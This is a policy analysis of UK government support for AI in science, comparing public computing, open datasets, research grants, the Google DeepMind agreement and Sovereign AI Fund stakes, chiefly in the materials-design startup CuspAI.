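The government has spent more than twice as much on computers for AI research as it has allotted to the strategy. The AI Research Resource (AIRR) began with two machines, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge, which together cost about £300 million. Isambard-AI cost £225 million, according to the University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs*. Cambridge has since upgraded Dawn for £36 million and renamed it Zenith. Hazell (2026), in *UK Sovereign AI*, estimates that Zenith performs roughly six times as well as Dawn, and expects another AIRR supercomputer, costing £750 million, to start operating in 2030.

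Researchers apply to AIRR for GPU hours, not money. The strategy set out three sizes of award:

- up to 10,000 GPU hours over three months, for people trying out AI in their research
- 200,000 to 1 million GPU hours over six months, for ambitious projects in the five priority fields
- up to 1.4 million GPU hours over two weeks, which takes up about 80% of the system, for work on a mission.

The UK government says Isambard-AI has 5,448 chips. Running continuously, they would supply about 48 million GPU hours a year. An award of 1 million hours therefore equals using the entire machine for nearly eight days.

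Companies can use AIRR too. In a parliamentary answer in February 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Narayan said it was free for scientists, public bodies, startups and other small and medium-sized businesses. In March the government announced a route for startups. Digital Watch's *UK opens supercomputing access to boost AI startups* put the value of this access at around £20 million a year. The Sovereign AI Fund doubled the allowance in June.

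The announcements give no total in GPU hours, so it is unclear what percentage of AIRR this represents. If the six startups that won time in April had each received the maximum of 1 million hours, they would have used about an eighth of Isambard-AI's annual capacity. The actual share must be lower, because one of the six, the coding company Cosine, received 500,000 hours. Startups had requested 67 million hours by June, which would occupy all of Isambard-AI for almost 17 months, so most applicants must have received less than they requested.

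Companies can also compete with academics for time on the Isambard-AI supercomputer through UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity*. Materials science is among the eligible subjects. The scheme offers 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU hours but no cash.

The state still owns the machines afterwards, but it usually gets no share of what people make with them. The Sovereign AI Fund's rights of first refusal are an exception, because they let the public gain if a startup does well, according to the UK government's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*. Tarre (2026) reports in *UK backs Cosine with GPU hours for sovereign AI push* that Cosine is one of the companies that gave the fund an option on its next funding round. Awarding computing time lets the fund watch a company's work, at fairly low cost, before deciding whether to invest.

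In its first year, Isambard-AI supported around 1,000 projects with more than 4,000 users, and every call for applications was oversubscribed. These figures are good evidence of demand, but they don't measure discoveries. The most relevant result for materials so far is probably MACE, an AI model from Gábor Csányi's team at Cambridge that predicts how atoms interact. The team trained versions of it on Isambard-AI. MACE has a similar purpose to Meta's Universal Model for Atoms, which CuspAI's Foundry uses.

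One of the startups, Doubleword, is running AI models on Isambard-AI at 90% to 95% below the cost of other leading providers, according to Hazell, who works at the Bristol centre that runs the machine. Hazell gives no details of how Doubleword made the comparison. The saving could be much smaller if the figure leaves out the cost of the supercomputer, which Doubleword uses for free.

### Shared data

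The best example of a public dataset is OpenBind, which is for drug discovery. Many drugs work by attaching to a protein. AI has become good at predicting the shapes of proteins, but it is much worse at predicting which molecules will attach to them and how strongly, largely because there are too few measurements to learn from. The OpenBind consortium makes these measurements in bulk at Diamond Light Source, the national X-ray facility in Oxfordshire. The government has invested £8 million in OpenBind, starting in June 2025 with money from the team that later launched the Sovereign AI Fund.

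The consortium announced its first results in May 2026, in the University of Oxford's *OpenBind releases first open dataset and AI model for drug discovery* (2026). The results cover one protein from EV-A71, a virus that causes hand, foot and mouth disease. The dataset has detailed X-ray images of 699 compounds attached to the protein. According to the University of Oxford, the researchers also measured how strongly 601 of these compounds bind to it. Labmate Online's *OpenBind releases first open AI-ready dataset to accelerate drug discovery* reports that the consortium made 800 measurements in seven months, and that a dataset of this size would often have taken several years. The consortium then used Isambard-AI to train a model on the data.

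Anyone in the world can use OpenBind's data and model for free, according to Diamond Light Source's *OpenBind's first data and model release marks a milestone*. The state has therefore paid for something useful without getting any exclusive right to it. Foreign drug companies benefit as much as British ones, so any special gain for Britain has to come from the skills and equipment the project builds up in the UK.

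OpenBind is also working far below the pace its goal requires. AcademicJobs, a recruitment website, gives that goal as more than 500,000 pairs of proteins and molecules over five years, or about 100,000 a year. The consortium's early pace was roughly 1,400 measurements a year, so it would need to go about 70 times faster. Much of the first seven months probably went on getting the equipment to work together, and the pace should rise.

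The Sovereign AI Fund's grants for datasets and automated laboratories apply the same idea to startups. Under the *Sovereign AI Strategic Assets Grants Programme*, the public contribution depends on who can use the result. The fund may pay the full eligible cost of a project if its creator won't exploit it commercially and it will be open to everyone on equal terms. For a commercial project, the fund normally pays up to half, and private sources must supply the rest. It will consider paying 70% if the project could not otherwise go ahead and other firms will have broad, enforceable access.

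The first round had only £9 million in total, which was also the maximum for a single grant, so there may have been just one winner. It is not clear who won.

These grants are part of a £282 million offer of research support the government described at the fund's launch. If the £282 million comes out of the fund's original £500 million, as seems likely, less than half of that sum was ever available for buying shares.

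### Grants and contracts for research

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a public body that funds unusually speculative research. In 2025 it invited proposals for "AI scientists", meaning systems that can reason about a scientific problem, plan experiments and carry them out. ARIA's *AI Scientist* reports 245 applications, more than for any earlier ARIA call. ARIA doubled the budget from £3 million to £6 million and chose 12 projects, just under 5% of the applications. The average of £500,000 per project was also the most ARIA had said it would pay for one.

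Two of the grants are close to CuspAI's work. One funds Andrew Cooper and Gabriella Pizzuto at Liverpool, who are trying to give their mobile robot "a (better) brain". The other went to Lila Sciences for an "AI NanoScientist", according to ARIA. Lila is one of CuspAI's American rivals, so the British state is funding a competitor of a company that it partly owns. The grant is tiny compared with Lila's $200 million seed round and probably makes no difference to the competition. ARIA is funding the projects mainly to gain information. It described the call as exploratory and planned to use the results to decide what to fund next, which could include a full research programme on AI scientists. The projects are short, but ARIA's list still shows these two as active, so it is too early to judge them.

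The government has also promised the venture capital firm Pillar VC up to £5 million to expand its Encode fellowships, which place AI researchers in scientific laboratories for a year (Pillar VC, 2025). The public has no claim on what the fellows discover, but more scientists in British laboratories learn to use AI.

Contracts are a newer form of support. Sovereign AI can spend up to £100 million on new AI systems for government, and suppliers keep the intellectual property. EconoTimes' *U.K. Awards First Sovereign AI Contracts Worth £5.1 Million* (2026) reports that the first two contracts went to Arondite, for defence, and Doubleword, for cheaper ways to run AI models. Neither is for scientific research, but Doubleword received its £2 million contract less than eight months after it was awarded computing time, so a startup can move fairly quickly from one kind of support to another.

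### The agreement with Google DeepMind

In December 2025 the government announced a partnership with Google DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory. The partnership covers materials science, clean energy and AI safety research, according to Fortune (2025). UKTN (2025) describes the agreement as a memorandum of understanding. Such memoranda normally record what both sides intend to do without legally binding them, so the government may have little recourse if DeepMind changes its plans.

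Google DeepMind (2025) promised to open its first automated laboratory, devoted to materials science, in the UK in 2026. The laboratory would work closely with Gemini, Google's AI model, and make and test hundreds of materials a day, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind partners with UK government to boost AI research*. Liverpool's robot ran about 86 experiments a day, though the two kinds of work may not be very comparable. One of DeepMind's main aims is to find materials that superconduct, or carry electricity without resistance, at ordinary temperatures and pressures. These could reduce power losses in electrical grids and make medical scanners cheaper.

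It is unclear whether the laboratory has opened. Google will own it, and presumably its discoveries too. The public benefit would come from having the staff and equipment in Britain, and from British scientists' access to DeepMind's tools. These include AlphaGenome, which helps to interpret DNA, and an "AI co-scientist", a virtual collaborator. DeepMind cites the almost 190,000 researchers in the UK who have used AlphaFold, but this is weak evidence for what the agreement will add, because AlphaFold's predictions were already free to scientists everywhere.

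The laboratory could also become a serious competitor to CuspAI. DeepMind and CuspAI both want to find materials for computer chips, and DeepMind has Google's funding. This competition might affect the value of the government's shares in CuspAI, but it may not matter much for the strategy as a whole, which is meant to have the best research done in Britain, whoever does it.

### Shares in Isomorphic Labs and Potential Sciences

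Besides CuspAI, the Sovereign AI Fund has bought shares in two companies that use AI for chemistry and medicine. The first was Isomorphic Labs, which designs drugs. DeepMind launched Isomorphic Labs in 2021, and Demis Hassabis leads both of them. The fund announced the investment on 12 May 2026 in the UK government publication *Government's Sovereign AI invests in British-founded AI company*.

The University of Oxford announced OpenBind's first data on the same day. Through OpenBind, the government helped to give information about drugs to everyone, including Isomorphic, while the fund bought part of Isomorphic, which keeps its best models to itself. If Isomorphic's drugs succeed, the public will make some money from the shares, but the government has not announced any right to use the models or to buy the drugs at a lower price. Sovereign AI (2026) justifies the investment mostly by the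 importance of the technology and Hassabis's record. Like CuspAI, Isomorphic already had plenty of private money.

Potential Sciences is a better comparison, because it works on a similar problem at a much earlier stage. It received money from the fund and time on AIRR, and it wants to design new chemicals, starting with medicines. Like CuspAI, it faces a shortage of experimental data, so it calculates how molecules behave from the laws of physics and trains AI on the results. These calculations normally take a lot of computing power. Hatem Helal, the founder, says the company has rewritten the software for modern AI chips and made it 100 times more efficient.

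The fund invested in Potential Sciences' seed round, which the Cabinet Office describes only as "eight-figure", presumably meaning at least £10 million. The other investors were mostly small venture firms, along with individuals such as Patrick Collison, a founder of the payments company Stripe. The fund's contribution is secret, as it is for CuspAI, but £5 million would have been half of a £10 million round or a quarter of a £20 million one, compared with 1.5% of CuspAI's round. Unless the fund invested unusually little, it almost certainly supplied a much larger share of Potential Sciences' round than of CuspAI's.

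Computing time is also worth more to the smaller company. If a GPU hour costs £2 to rent commercially, the maximum award of 1 million hours would save a company £2 million, which is a fifth of a £10 million round but only 0.6% of what CuspAI raised. Potential Sciences mostly runs calculations on GPUs, so it can turn public computing time almost directly into the data it needs. CuspAI also needs a lot of computing power, but it can afford to rent it, and its shareholder Nvidia supplies computing infrastructure to the Foundry.

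The investment in Potential Sciences is a month old, so it has no results yet. It is a riskier use of public money than the CuspAI investment, since seed-stage companies often fail, but the state's contribution is much easier to see.

### Whether CuspAI has had other public support

There is no public sign that CuspAI has received a government grant or time on AIRR. Sovereign AI mentioned neither when it announced the deal, and it would probably have publicised any computing time, as the government did for Potential Sciences.

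This doesn't rule out smaller awards. Most of the roughly 1,000 projects on Isambard-AI have had little publicity, and public funders make many modest research grants without a press release. Searching UKRI's published records would be a better way to check for grants than relying on the fund's announcements. CuspAI may also have benefited indirectly, since it has recruited from Imperial College London and works with Cambridge and the Henry Royce Institute, all of which receive public research money.

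CuspAI could still apply for computing time, but the fund said in April that its awards were for areas where a lack of large-scale computing was the main obstacle to progress. A company that has just raised $450 million might struggle to make that case.

The table compares the CuspAI investment with the main alternatives.

| Tool | Example | Public sum | What the public owns or can use afterwards |
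|---|---|---|---|
| Public computing | Isambard-AI | £225m | The machine, which researchers and companies can apply to use |
| Computing time for a startup | Cosine | 500,000 GPU hours | An option to invest in its next round |
| Open data | OpenBind | £8m | Data and an AI model, free to everyone |
| Research grants | ARIA's AI scientists | £6m for 12 projects | Findings to guide later funding |
| Voluntary agreement | Google DeepMind | None known | Access to some AI tools; Google owns the laboratory |
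| Shares | Isomorphic Labs | Undisclosed | A small part of the company |
| Shares and computing time | Potential Sciences | Undisclosed | Part of the company, probably a larger one |
| Shares | CuspAI | Undisclosed | Probably about 1% of the company or less |

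## The government's case for owning part of CuspAI

Shares in CuspAI give the public much less to use than an open dataset or a supercomputer would, so the case for buying them depends on what the company might become and how much of it stays in Britain. The government has never set out that case in full. Readers have to piece it together from a short announcement, one sentence from a minister, and the speeches and strategy papers that explain the Sovereign AI Fund in general.

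### What the government said about CuspAI

In its July announcement, Sovereign AI says it expects new materials to make whole industries possible, as silicon chips and lithium-ion batteries did, but notes that finding one often takes years or decades of experiments. The fund thinks decades of scientific progress could fit into years if CuspAI can design materials on demand. It lists five uses: better batteries, more powerful semiconductors, removing PFAS from water, carbon capture, and advanced manufacturing.

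This is a decent argument for caring about materials discovery, since one method could help with several expensive problems at once, but it isn't yet a reason for the UK government to own shares. British factories could use a better battery no matter who designed it, and the list of problems would be the same if CuspAI were based in California.

The fund believes the UK can produce AI companies of global importance. Josephine Kant promises to help companies like CuspAI grow there, "not despite being in the UK, but because of it". By saying "despite", she concedes that Britain has been a harder place to grow a company than it should be, but she thinks the state can make the location an advantage.

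The only ministerial statement on the deal appears to be a sentence from Liz Kendall about energy and climate change, quoted by GMX. Kendall did not explain why the state should be a shareholder. The government published press releases about Isomorphic Labs, OLIX and Fractile, but apparently not about CuspAI. The most likely reason is that the prime minister changed on the day of the announcement.

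### The argument for the fund as a whole

The government has made a longer argument for the fund in general. It has four premises:

1. Britain produces strong science and promising AI companies.
2. As these companies grow, they raise money abroad, and jobs, research and profits tend to follow.
3. Public money, combined with other help from the state, attracts private investors and gives companies reasons to stay.
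4. If the companies succeed, the taxpayer shares the gains.

There is good evidence that British science is strong. In its May 2026 strategy, Sovereign AI cites Europe's largest group of tech "unicorns", startups worth more than $1 billion, and AI venture funding that doubled to $7.9 billion in a year. CuspAI, with its recruits from Imperial College London, is a reasonable example of this strength, though some of the credit for Max Welling's work belongs to the Netherlands.

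The worry about companies moving abroad is based partly on past experience. The fund's strategy cites DeepMind and the chip designer ARM as British successes, but says too many companies have had to raise capital abroad. Narayan (2026), in *Minister Narayan AI speech at Founders Forum*, told founders that no working-age person in Britain had seen a startup reach the top ten of the FTSE, the index of the largest companies on the London stock market. EMEA Finance reports that fewer than half of Britain's top AI academics stay in the country.

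However, a company can take foreign money without leaving. The journalist Gavin Haynes writes in UnHerd (2026) that Demis Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google in 2014 on condition that its headquarters stayed in Britain. Haynes credits that condition with anchoring the cluster of technology companies around King's Cross in London. Most of CuspAI's money is also foreign and its headquarters are in Cambridge, so the main risk for Britain is that the company will put its next few hundred employees abroad.

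The government offers companies help such as computing time and fast visas as well as money, because, as Sovereign AI concedes on its home page, "any serious VC can write a cheque". In *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI*, Kendall (2026) promised founders that they would never have to choose between their ambition and their home. The fund also hopes for "crowding in", where public money attracts private money that would otherwise have stayed out.

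In a December 2025 letter to the House of Commons science committee, Kendall wrote that one government research programme aims to attract £1.5 billion of private spending with £500 million of public money. In the six years after a first research grant, a firm's employment grows by 21% and its turnover by 23% compared with similar unsupported firms (Kendall, 2025). The £1.5 billion is a target. The growth figures are better evidence, but they are for grants rather than public stakes, and a firm receiving its first grant is very different from one raising $450 million. None of these figures shows whether a public stake keeps a company in the country.

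Narayan also cited Inmos as a precedent in his February speech. A Labour government put £50 million into the new semiconductor company in 1978. In Narayan's account, Margaret Thatcher's government sold it too early and it did not survive, but today's semiconductor cluster in Wales grew from its factory there. Some Inmos workers joined Acorn, the Cambridge computer company from which ARM emerged.

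This history is fairly good evidence that public investment can leave something useful behind even when the company fails. It is weaker evidence that the government should buy shares. The public sector helped Acorn as a customer, by contracting it to make the BBC's home computer, and a foreign buyer still acquired ARM in 2016.

The fund also defines staying in Britain loosely. In its August press release on OLIX, the UK government described all the companies the fund supports as "firmly anchored in the UK", with their founders, leadership, operating headquarters or a large proportion of their staff in the country. Any one of the four seems to be enough. CuspAI easily qualifies, and would probably still qualify if it did most of its hiring abroad.

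The government states its promise to taxpayers more confidently than the other three premises. "We want Sovereign AI to create a return for the Exchequer, and it will," the fund's spokesperson, Michael Gaffney, told EMEA Finance in July. Gaffney accepts that some investments will fail but expects the fund to do well overall. His reasons are that the AI sector grew 23 times faster than the economy last year and that wider use of AI could add £55 billion to £140 billion to national output.

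Despite these figures, the fund may not make money. An investor can lose money in a booming industry by paying too much, and much of the gain from using AI will go to the businesses that use it. Fairness is a better argument for the government owning shares. If the state helps a company with visas, computers and contracts, the public should get part of the profit, and shares are a simple way to arrange that. For CuspAI, though, the public would receive only small sums.

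In the CuspAI announcement, the fund used only part of this argument. It relied on the quality of the science and the founders, and on Kant's promise that Britain can be a good place to grow. It only hinted at the risk of companies moving abroad, and it didn't mention crowding in, a return for the taxpayer, sovereignty or bargaining power. A short announcement doesn't need to make the full policy case, but the fund probably left out some of these points because American investors led the round and had apparently settled its price by June. It would have been awkward to complain about foreign capital or to take credit for attracting it.

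### A "sovereign edge" and the official definition

The fund's name suggests a larger purpose of sovereign capability, meaning a country's ability to make its own choices about a technology. People disagree about how much ownership or control this requires. The fund's May strategy calls for a "sovereign edge", which means concentrating on a few existing British strengths. It rejects a "sovereign wall", in which Britain would try to supply every part of AI itself, from chips to finished products, because Britain could miss the best breakthroughs from elsewhere.

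The fund aims to increase other countries' need for Britain rather than reduce Britain's need for them, and it wants many more British companies to become "indispensable". *Rebuilding Britain for the new world* (Kendall, 2026), an April speech at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, had called for Britain to be a "keystone" in the world's technology. In the accompanying press release, *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*, the government promised to focus on a few things "so crucial that we can never be cut out". In June it took the same approach to chips in its *UK AI Hardware Plan*, which rules out copying entire supply chains.

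CuspAI fits the idea of a British edge quite well, because Britain has strong materials research. It is much less clear that government backing was decisive, because the company has so many other investors.

The official definition of sovereign AI capability is even looser. The science committee had asked Kendall to define the term, assess how much of this capability Britain has, and provide a way to measure it. In a December letter, Kendall defined it as "ensuring the UK has what it needs to become a global leader in AI", which includes domestic infrastructure and support for promising British companies to grow and compete with established ones. Kendall then listed spending commitments, including £250 million for computing and the £137 million for AI for science, but gave neither an assessment nor a way to measure the capability.

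Under this definition, a company doesn't have to be British-owned or British-controlled. CuspAI qualifies if it grows in Britain and competes with larger rivals. But almost any successful AI company in the country would also qualify, so the definition is little help in choosing between them.

By April, Kendall was describing AI sovereignty differently, as "reducing over dependencies and increasing resilience" in areas that matter most to the country. It is harder to justify an investment on this definition, because the government has to name something Britain depends on and explain how the company would change that. CuspAI may meet this standard. GMX reports that the company is looking for alternatives to iridium and ruthenium, two metals that chipmakers use. Only a few countries mine them, so a substitute made from common elements would make industry in Britain and its allies less vulnerable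 to a shortage. The government has not made this argument for CuspAI, though it is arguably the best one available.

### Bargaining power

In June 2026 the US government abruptly placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two advanced models from the American company Anthropic. Coleman and Lawrence report in *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* that British users lost access for three weeks. Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone, including Americans, but the US government had shown it could decide who used them. Hazell called the episode the entire case for sovereign AI, because a country that rents its AI from abroad lets somebody else hold "the off switch".

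Owning part of CuspAI would not directly reduce Britain's need for American models, even if CuspAI were the best materials company in the world. Supporters of the fund argue that such stakes help indirectly, by giving Britain bargaining power. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) makes this argument. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, published it three days after the CuspAI deal.

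Cavanaugh and Singer argue that a few American and Chinese companies develop the most advanced AI, and that Britain cannot be sure of getting it on acceptable terms. British companies that the US and China need would give Britain "something to offer" in return. Cavanaugh and Singer count AI models for scientific research among Britain's strengths, but their examples of publicly backed companies are the chip designers Fractile and OLIX.

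The minister, Narayan, made a similar argument in February, telling founders that Britain needed to own more technology before it could demand more influence over it. Welcoming the OLIX deal in August, Narayan said, "Countries that build chips will build leverage."

ASML is the most encouraging comparison for a materials company. Chipmakers cannot make the most advanced chips without its machines, which makes the Netherlands far more important to the chip industry than its size would suggest. Britain would gain similar importance if CuspAI designed a material that every leading chipmaker needed and nobody else could supply an equivalent. ASML and Meta are both CuspAI customers, according to Tech.eu, so a company that builds advanced AI already wants what CuspAI is trying to make.

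CuspAI is a long way from that. Lila Sciences, Periodic Labs and Google DeepMind are all working on similar problems, so a customer that lost access to CuspAI could try somewhere else. CuspAI also depends on American companies, such as Nvidia and Meta, at least as much as they depend on it. And a material may be harder to withhold than a machine, because Britain has little left to deny a foreign manufacturer that already has the recipe and a licence to use it.

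A shareholder with around 1% of a company cannot tell it whom to sell to, but governments have other ways to do that. In June the US restricted Anthropic's models through export controls, without relying on shares, because Anthropic was an American company subject to American law. Britain's leverage over buyers of CuspAI's technology would likewise come mostly from having the company under British law. The stake would add to that leverage only if it helped to keep CuspAI in the country, so the argument from bargaining power depends on the earlier premise about giving companies reasons to stay.

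Coleman and Lawrence also want Britain to have leverage, but they consider safety expertise its main strategic asset. They want the government's new AI taskforce to secure guaranteed access to advanced AI by the end of this parliament, and they propose offering American companies good terms for building data centres in Britain in return for a promise of access. They do not list materials as a strategic asset, but their general principle, that the most durable leverage is technical capability others need, could apply to CuspAI if it became very successful.

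Recent events fit the case for safety expertise better than the case for owning companies. In *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, Butcher (2026) reported in October that the White House was reversing a decision to block British officials from testing advanced American models. Britain contributes the skill of its AI Security Institute to this testing. Coleman and Lawrence point out that the June controls had cut off the institute too, so even this leverage is far from secure.

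*What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026), from the think tank Chatham House, argues that Britain's gains from cheap AI will depend less on which models it can use than on whether it has the energy, factories and laboratories to turn them into products. This view suits CuspAI, which uses AI to design physical materials. But it also implies that the government should worry at least as much about whether British laboratories and factories can make what CuspAI designs.

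Chatham House also wants the fund to back British, European and Commonwealth partners who will build shared technology, and Kendall suggested in April that Britain invest jointly with its allies. CuspAI comes close to this, perhaps by accident, because the British, Dutch and Singaporean states all have money in it, but none of them seems to have presented it as a joint project. CuspAI also differs from the open-source work Chatham House has in mind, because its business relies heavily on exclusive data.

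### The turn to "reindustrialisation"

Under Kendall, the case for the fund was mostly about founders, speed and making Britain "an AI maker, not just an AI taker". In his first speech as prime minister, on the day of the CuspAI announcement, Andy Burnham instead emphasised "re-industrialising Britain, using public procurement to back British industry", as quoted by Computer Weekly. The next day, Sifted reported Narayan's promotion in *Kanishka Narayan named UK's first cabinet-level AI minister* (2026).

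The fund's press releases soon changed to match. In August, the government said that the OLIX investment would help drive "the modern reindustrialisation of Britain" and promised "good growth in every postcode". In November, when the fund invested in Fractile, the Cabinet Office promised that the returns from new technology would "directly benefit British workers". Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary, cited Fractile's plans to expand in Bristol as an example of reindustrialisation. Narayan complained that Britain had produced some of the best scientific ideas but other countries had built too much of the resulting industry.

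The new language sets a higher standard for the fund's companies. A startup with a Cambridge office and a high valuation could meet the official definition of sovereign capability, but reindustrialisation implies manufacturing in Britain. CuspAI designs materials for others to manufacture. Some of the best-known industrial partners in its Foundry, including Samsung, Hyundai and Tokyo Electron, are Asian, although a few are British. If a Korean factory makes a material that CuspAI designed in Cambridge, Britain gets research jobs and perhaps licence fees, but the manufacturing happens abroad.

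Haynes accuses Narayan of blurring the same distinction in chips, between designing and building them. Haynes thinks Britain is far too late to build a chip manufacturing industry but can still thrive in advanced materials science and in clusters of inventive companies like Cambridge's. Haynes therefore sees a future for companies like CuspAI, despite this scepticism about reindustrialisation.

Since July, ministers have said much more about chips than about materials. They have estimated that winning 5% of a trillion-dollar world chip market would bring Britain $50 billion in revenue, but have given no comparable figure for materials.

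## The case that the support is too small

Some critics support the government's aim of growing AI companies in Britain but think it has provided far too little money. Others worry more about customers, because young companies also need buyers. James Wise, who chairs the Sovereign AI Fund, told the *Anglofuturism* podcast that the complaint that £500 million is far too small to matter was partly fair, as was the opposite complaint that the state should stay out of venture capital.

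### The size of the fund

In UK Sovereign AI's *24 months*, Liz Kendall set the goal of building a trillion-pound company to earn Britain "a seat at the global table". CuspAI, valued at roughly £1.9 billion, would have to become more than 500 times as valuable to meet that goal.

Wise compared the fund with the $65 billion that Anthropic had raised in a single round. The fund's original £500 million would have covered about 1% of that, and Wise thinks no British institution could have provided the full $65 billion. He mostly blames pension rules. A cap on fees has helped to keep British pension funds out of venture capital, so Canadian, Danish and American investors have shared in the profits from British startups while few Britons have. If he is right, doubling the fund would help much less than changing the pension rules.

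Sovereign AI's official reply, given in May, is that Britain can succeed "not by outspending larger economies, but by concentrating resources". This is sensible, since Britain would lose a spending race with the United States. But the fund doesn't concentrate its money much, because it spreads fairly small investments over six sectors.

At the normal maximum of £10 million each, the fund's nine known investments would have cost £90 million. Even if £282 million of the original £500 million was for research support, well over half of the money for buying shares would remain unspent. Unless the fund has made some large exceptions, the limit on each investment probably restricts it more than its total size does. It could invest larger amounts in fewer companies without any new money.

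Companies that outgrow the fund can also turn to the British Business Bank. In a response published in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Investing in the UK economy* (2026), the government reported that the bank had invested over £600 million in growing British companies since October 2025. That is more than the Sovereign AI Fund's original budget, invested in less than a year.

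### The £20 billion letter

On 28 September 2026, a group of technology executives sent an open letter to Andy Burnham and Kanishka Narayan asking for at least £20 billion over five years. *'Resilience or reliance'* (Koopman, 2026) reports that the British AI company Cosine coordinated the letter. The signatories included senior figures from BT, Telefónica Tech, Leonardo, HPE, Kainos and Sopra Steria. They argued that countries without reliable computing power and AI models would depend on decisions made elsewhere. They wanted a government plan within 90 days and a ten-year cross-party strategy.

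Several signatories would probably gain from the spending. Cosine is training a model called Lumen Sovereign on Isambard-AI with computing time from the fund, as Tech.eu's *Cosine secures industry backing for Britain's first sovereign frontier model* (2026) describes. BT, Leonardo and Telefónica Tech are helping to shape that model, according to Cosine's *Building Lumen Sovereign*. BT is also building AI data centres with the computing company Nscale, Hazell reports. These commercial interests are a good reason to treat £20 billion as a negotiating position. The signatories could still be right that more support is needed, since companies that run networks may well notice shortages before ministers do.

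The letter's call for £20 billion is also a poor benchmark for a venture fund. *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the signatories wanted the money to go towards computing, power, data centres and networks. These cost far more than small stakes in startups. The supercomputer planned for 2030 will cost £750 million, more than the whole fund.

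Public spending on computing is a fairer comparison for the request. That supercomputer and a separate £400 million for AI chips come to £1.15 billion, about 6% of what the signatories want. The gap is smaller than this suggests, because taxpayers would not pay all of the £20 billion, which includes investment alongside private companies and guarantees to buy services. Hazell also reports private pledges of up to £2 billion from AMD and roughly £1.7 billion from Nebius, a provider of AI computing.

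The trade body UKAI was more concerned about coordination. It called the government's approach too fragmented and asked for a single plan in the autumn Budget (Woollacott, 2026).

### What other countries spend

Other governments seem to be spending far more. The law firm CMS compares the £500 million with InvestAI, through which the EU hopes to mobilise €200 billion, and with nearly C$1 billion that Canada has set aside for AI. France announced more than €100 billion at a summit in Paris in 2025, according to *Navigating AI Sovereignty* (2025), a policy paper from the University of Cambridge's ai@cam programme and Bennett School of Public Policy.

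None of these sums is for a venture fund. The EU's total includes private money that it hopes to attract, and private investors promised most of the French total. Britain's figure would also be much larger if it included private promises, because Microsoft and Google alone promised £27 billion in September 2025. Canada's sum is roughly equal to the British fund, but it also has to cover computing, which Britain funds from a separate budget.

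Public investors that buy shares in young companies, such as France's Bpifrance, would be a closer match. Two of them, Singapore's Temasek and the Dutch Invest-NL, own shares in CuspAI. Neither specialises in AI, so their total budgets would not be a fair comparison either. But Temasek co-led CuspAI's Series A ten months before Britain bought any shares, which suggests that Britain's investment was late as well as small.

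### Shares in return for research money

In October 2026 the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending for the House of Commons, complained that the research funder UKRI had taken too few risks with public money. The committee called UKRI "far too cautious" about taking shares in the companies it funds, according to Koopman (2026), in *UK tech race at risk from 'far too cautious' government, warns watchdog*. Its chair, Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, admitted that this was an unusual request from the committee, which more often complains that officials have taken too many risks.

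The committee found that British universities produce more new companies and patents relative to their research funding than American ones do, but that the companies struggle to raise enough money to grow. The public pays for the early research and often gets little back when a company succeeds. Times Higher Education's *Taxpayers ‘being short-changed’ when research commercialised* (2026) reports that the committee wants UKRI to recover more of this money. Clifton-Brown thinks small stakes or rights over inventions could give taxpayers a fair return without discouraging innovation.

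UKRI has been reluctant to do anything that might hold companies back. Its chief executive, Ian Chapman, said in September that its intellectual property terms were unusually liberal among G7 research funders and that it was reviewing them, according to Business Quarter's *UKRI reviews spinout intellectual property terms* (2026). The committee warned that Britain would miss opportunities while UKRI continued reviewing.

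UKRI's caution is understandable, because a university often already owns part of a new company and another public shareholder could put off private investors. But Woollacott (2026) reports in *UK government urged to take stakes in publicly-funded tech firms* that UKRI's budget for 2026–27 alone is £9.2 billion, 18 times the fund's original size. Much of that pays for university research that never leads to a company, but even a modest change in UKRI's terms could give the public shares in far more companies than the fund can afford to buy into.

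The committee's inquiry, UK Parliament's *Investment in research infrastructure*, was about laboratories and equipment, not the Sovereign AI Fund. Its findings support public shareholding in general but do little to justify the CuspAI deal. The committee wants the state to receive shares in return for support it already gives, often when a company is very young. In CuspAI's case, the fund apparently paid the full market price, and there is no public sign that UKRI had ever funded the company.

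### Whether the money is new

Stuart Lauchlan, writing for the technology site diginomica, accuses the government of announcing the same money repeatedly. If that is right, the total support is smaller than it looks.

A recent pledge outside the fund shows how this can happen. In October, Burnham promised £1 billion through UKRI for "world-leading clusters" of innovation. Salmon (2026) reports in *Where will the £1bn for world-leading clusters come from?* that the science minister, Chris McDonald, then told MPs the money would come from a "reprioritisation of activity within UKRI". The clusters may still benefit, but UKRI will have £1 billion less for other things.

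The two official figures for the fund's own Budget increase differ by £80 million. Over the same period, the government's budget for buying new AI systems through Sovereign AI grew by the same amount, from £100 million to £180 million. The Budget probably gave £60 million to the fund and £80 million to this procurement scheme, with the larger figure combining the two.

Sovereign AI now advertises a fund size of "£600M+", which fits only the larger figure. If this explanation is right, the advertised venture fund includes money for contracts, and anyone who adds the procurement scheme to the £640 million total will count at least £80 million twice. The £80 million seems to be new, so this double counting is slightly different from Lauchlan's complaint.

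### Companies without British customers

In the Cambridge paper, ai@cam argues that the government supports the supply of British AI, through research, computing and investment, but neglects demand for it. A young AI company needs customers for revenue and to show that its product works. Public bodies could be those customers, but they tend to buy from large foreign companies. This is perhaps the most useful criticism, because more money for the fund would not solve the problem.

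British companies then move to bigger markets or sell themselves to foreign owners, so Britain has paid to develop technology for overseas businesses while its public services depend on foreign suppliers. The paper cites Tract, an AI company that closed after two years because its founders found the British market "too small, fragmented, and resistant to change".

Tract is only one company, and many startups fail even in America. Much of the paper's other evidence about Britain's position comes from a workshop in July 2025. But the basic argument is plausible, and ai@cam accepts that Britain can't match its rivals' spending. It wants the government to become an "anchor customer" instead, a large and reliable early buyer.

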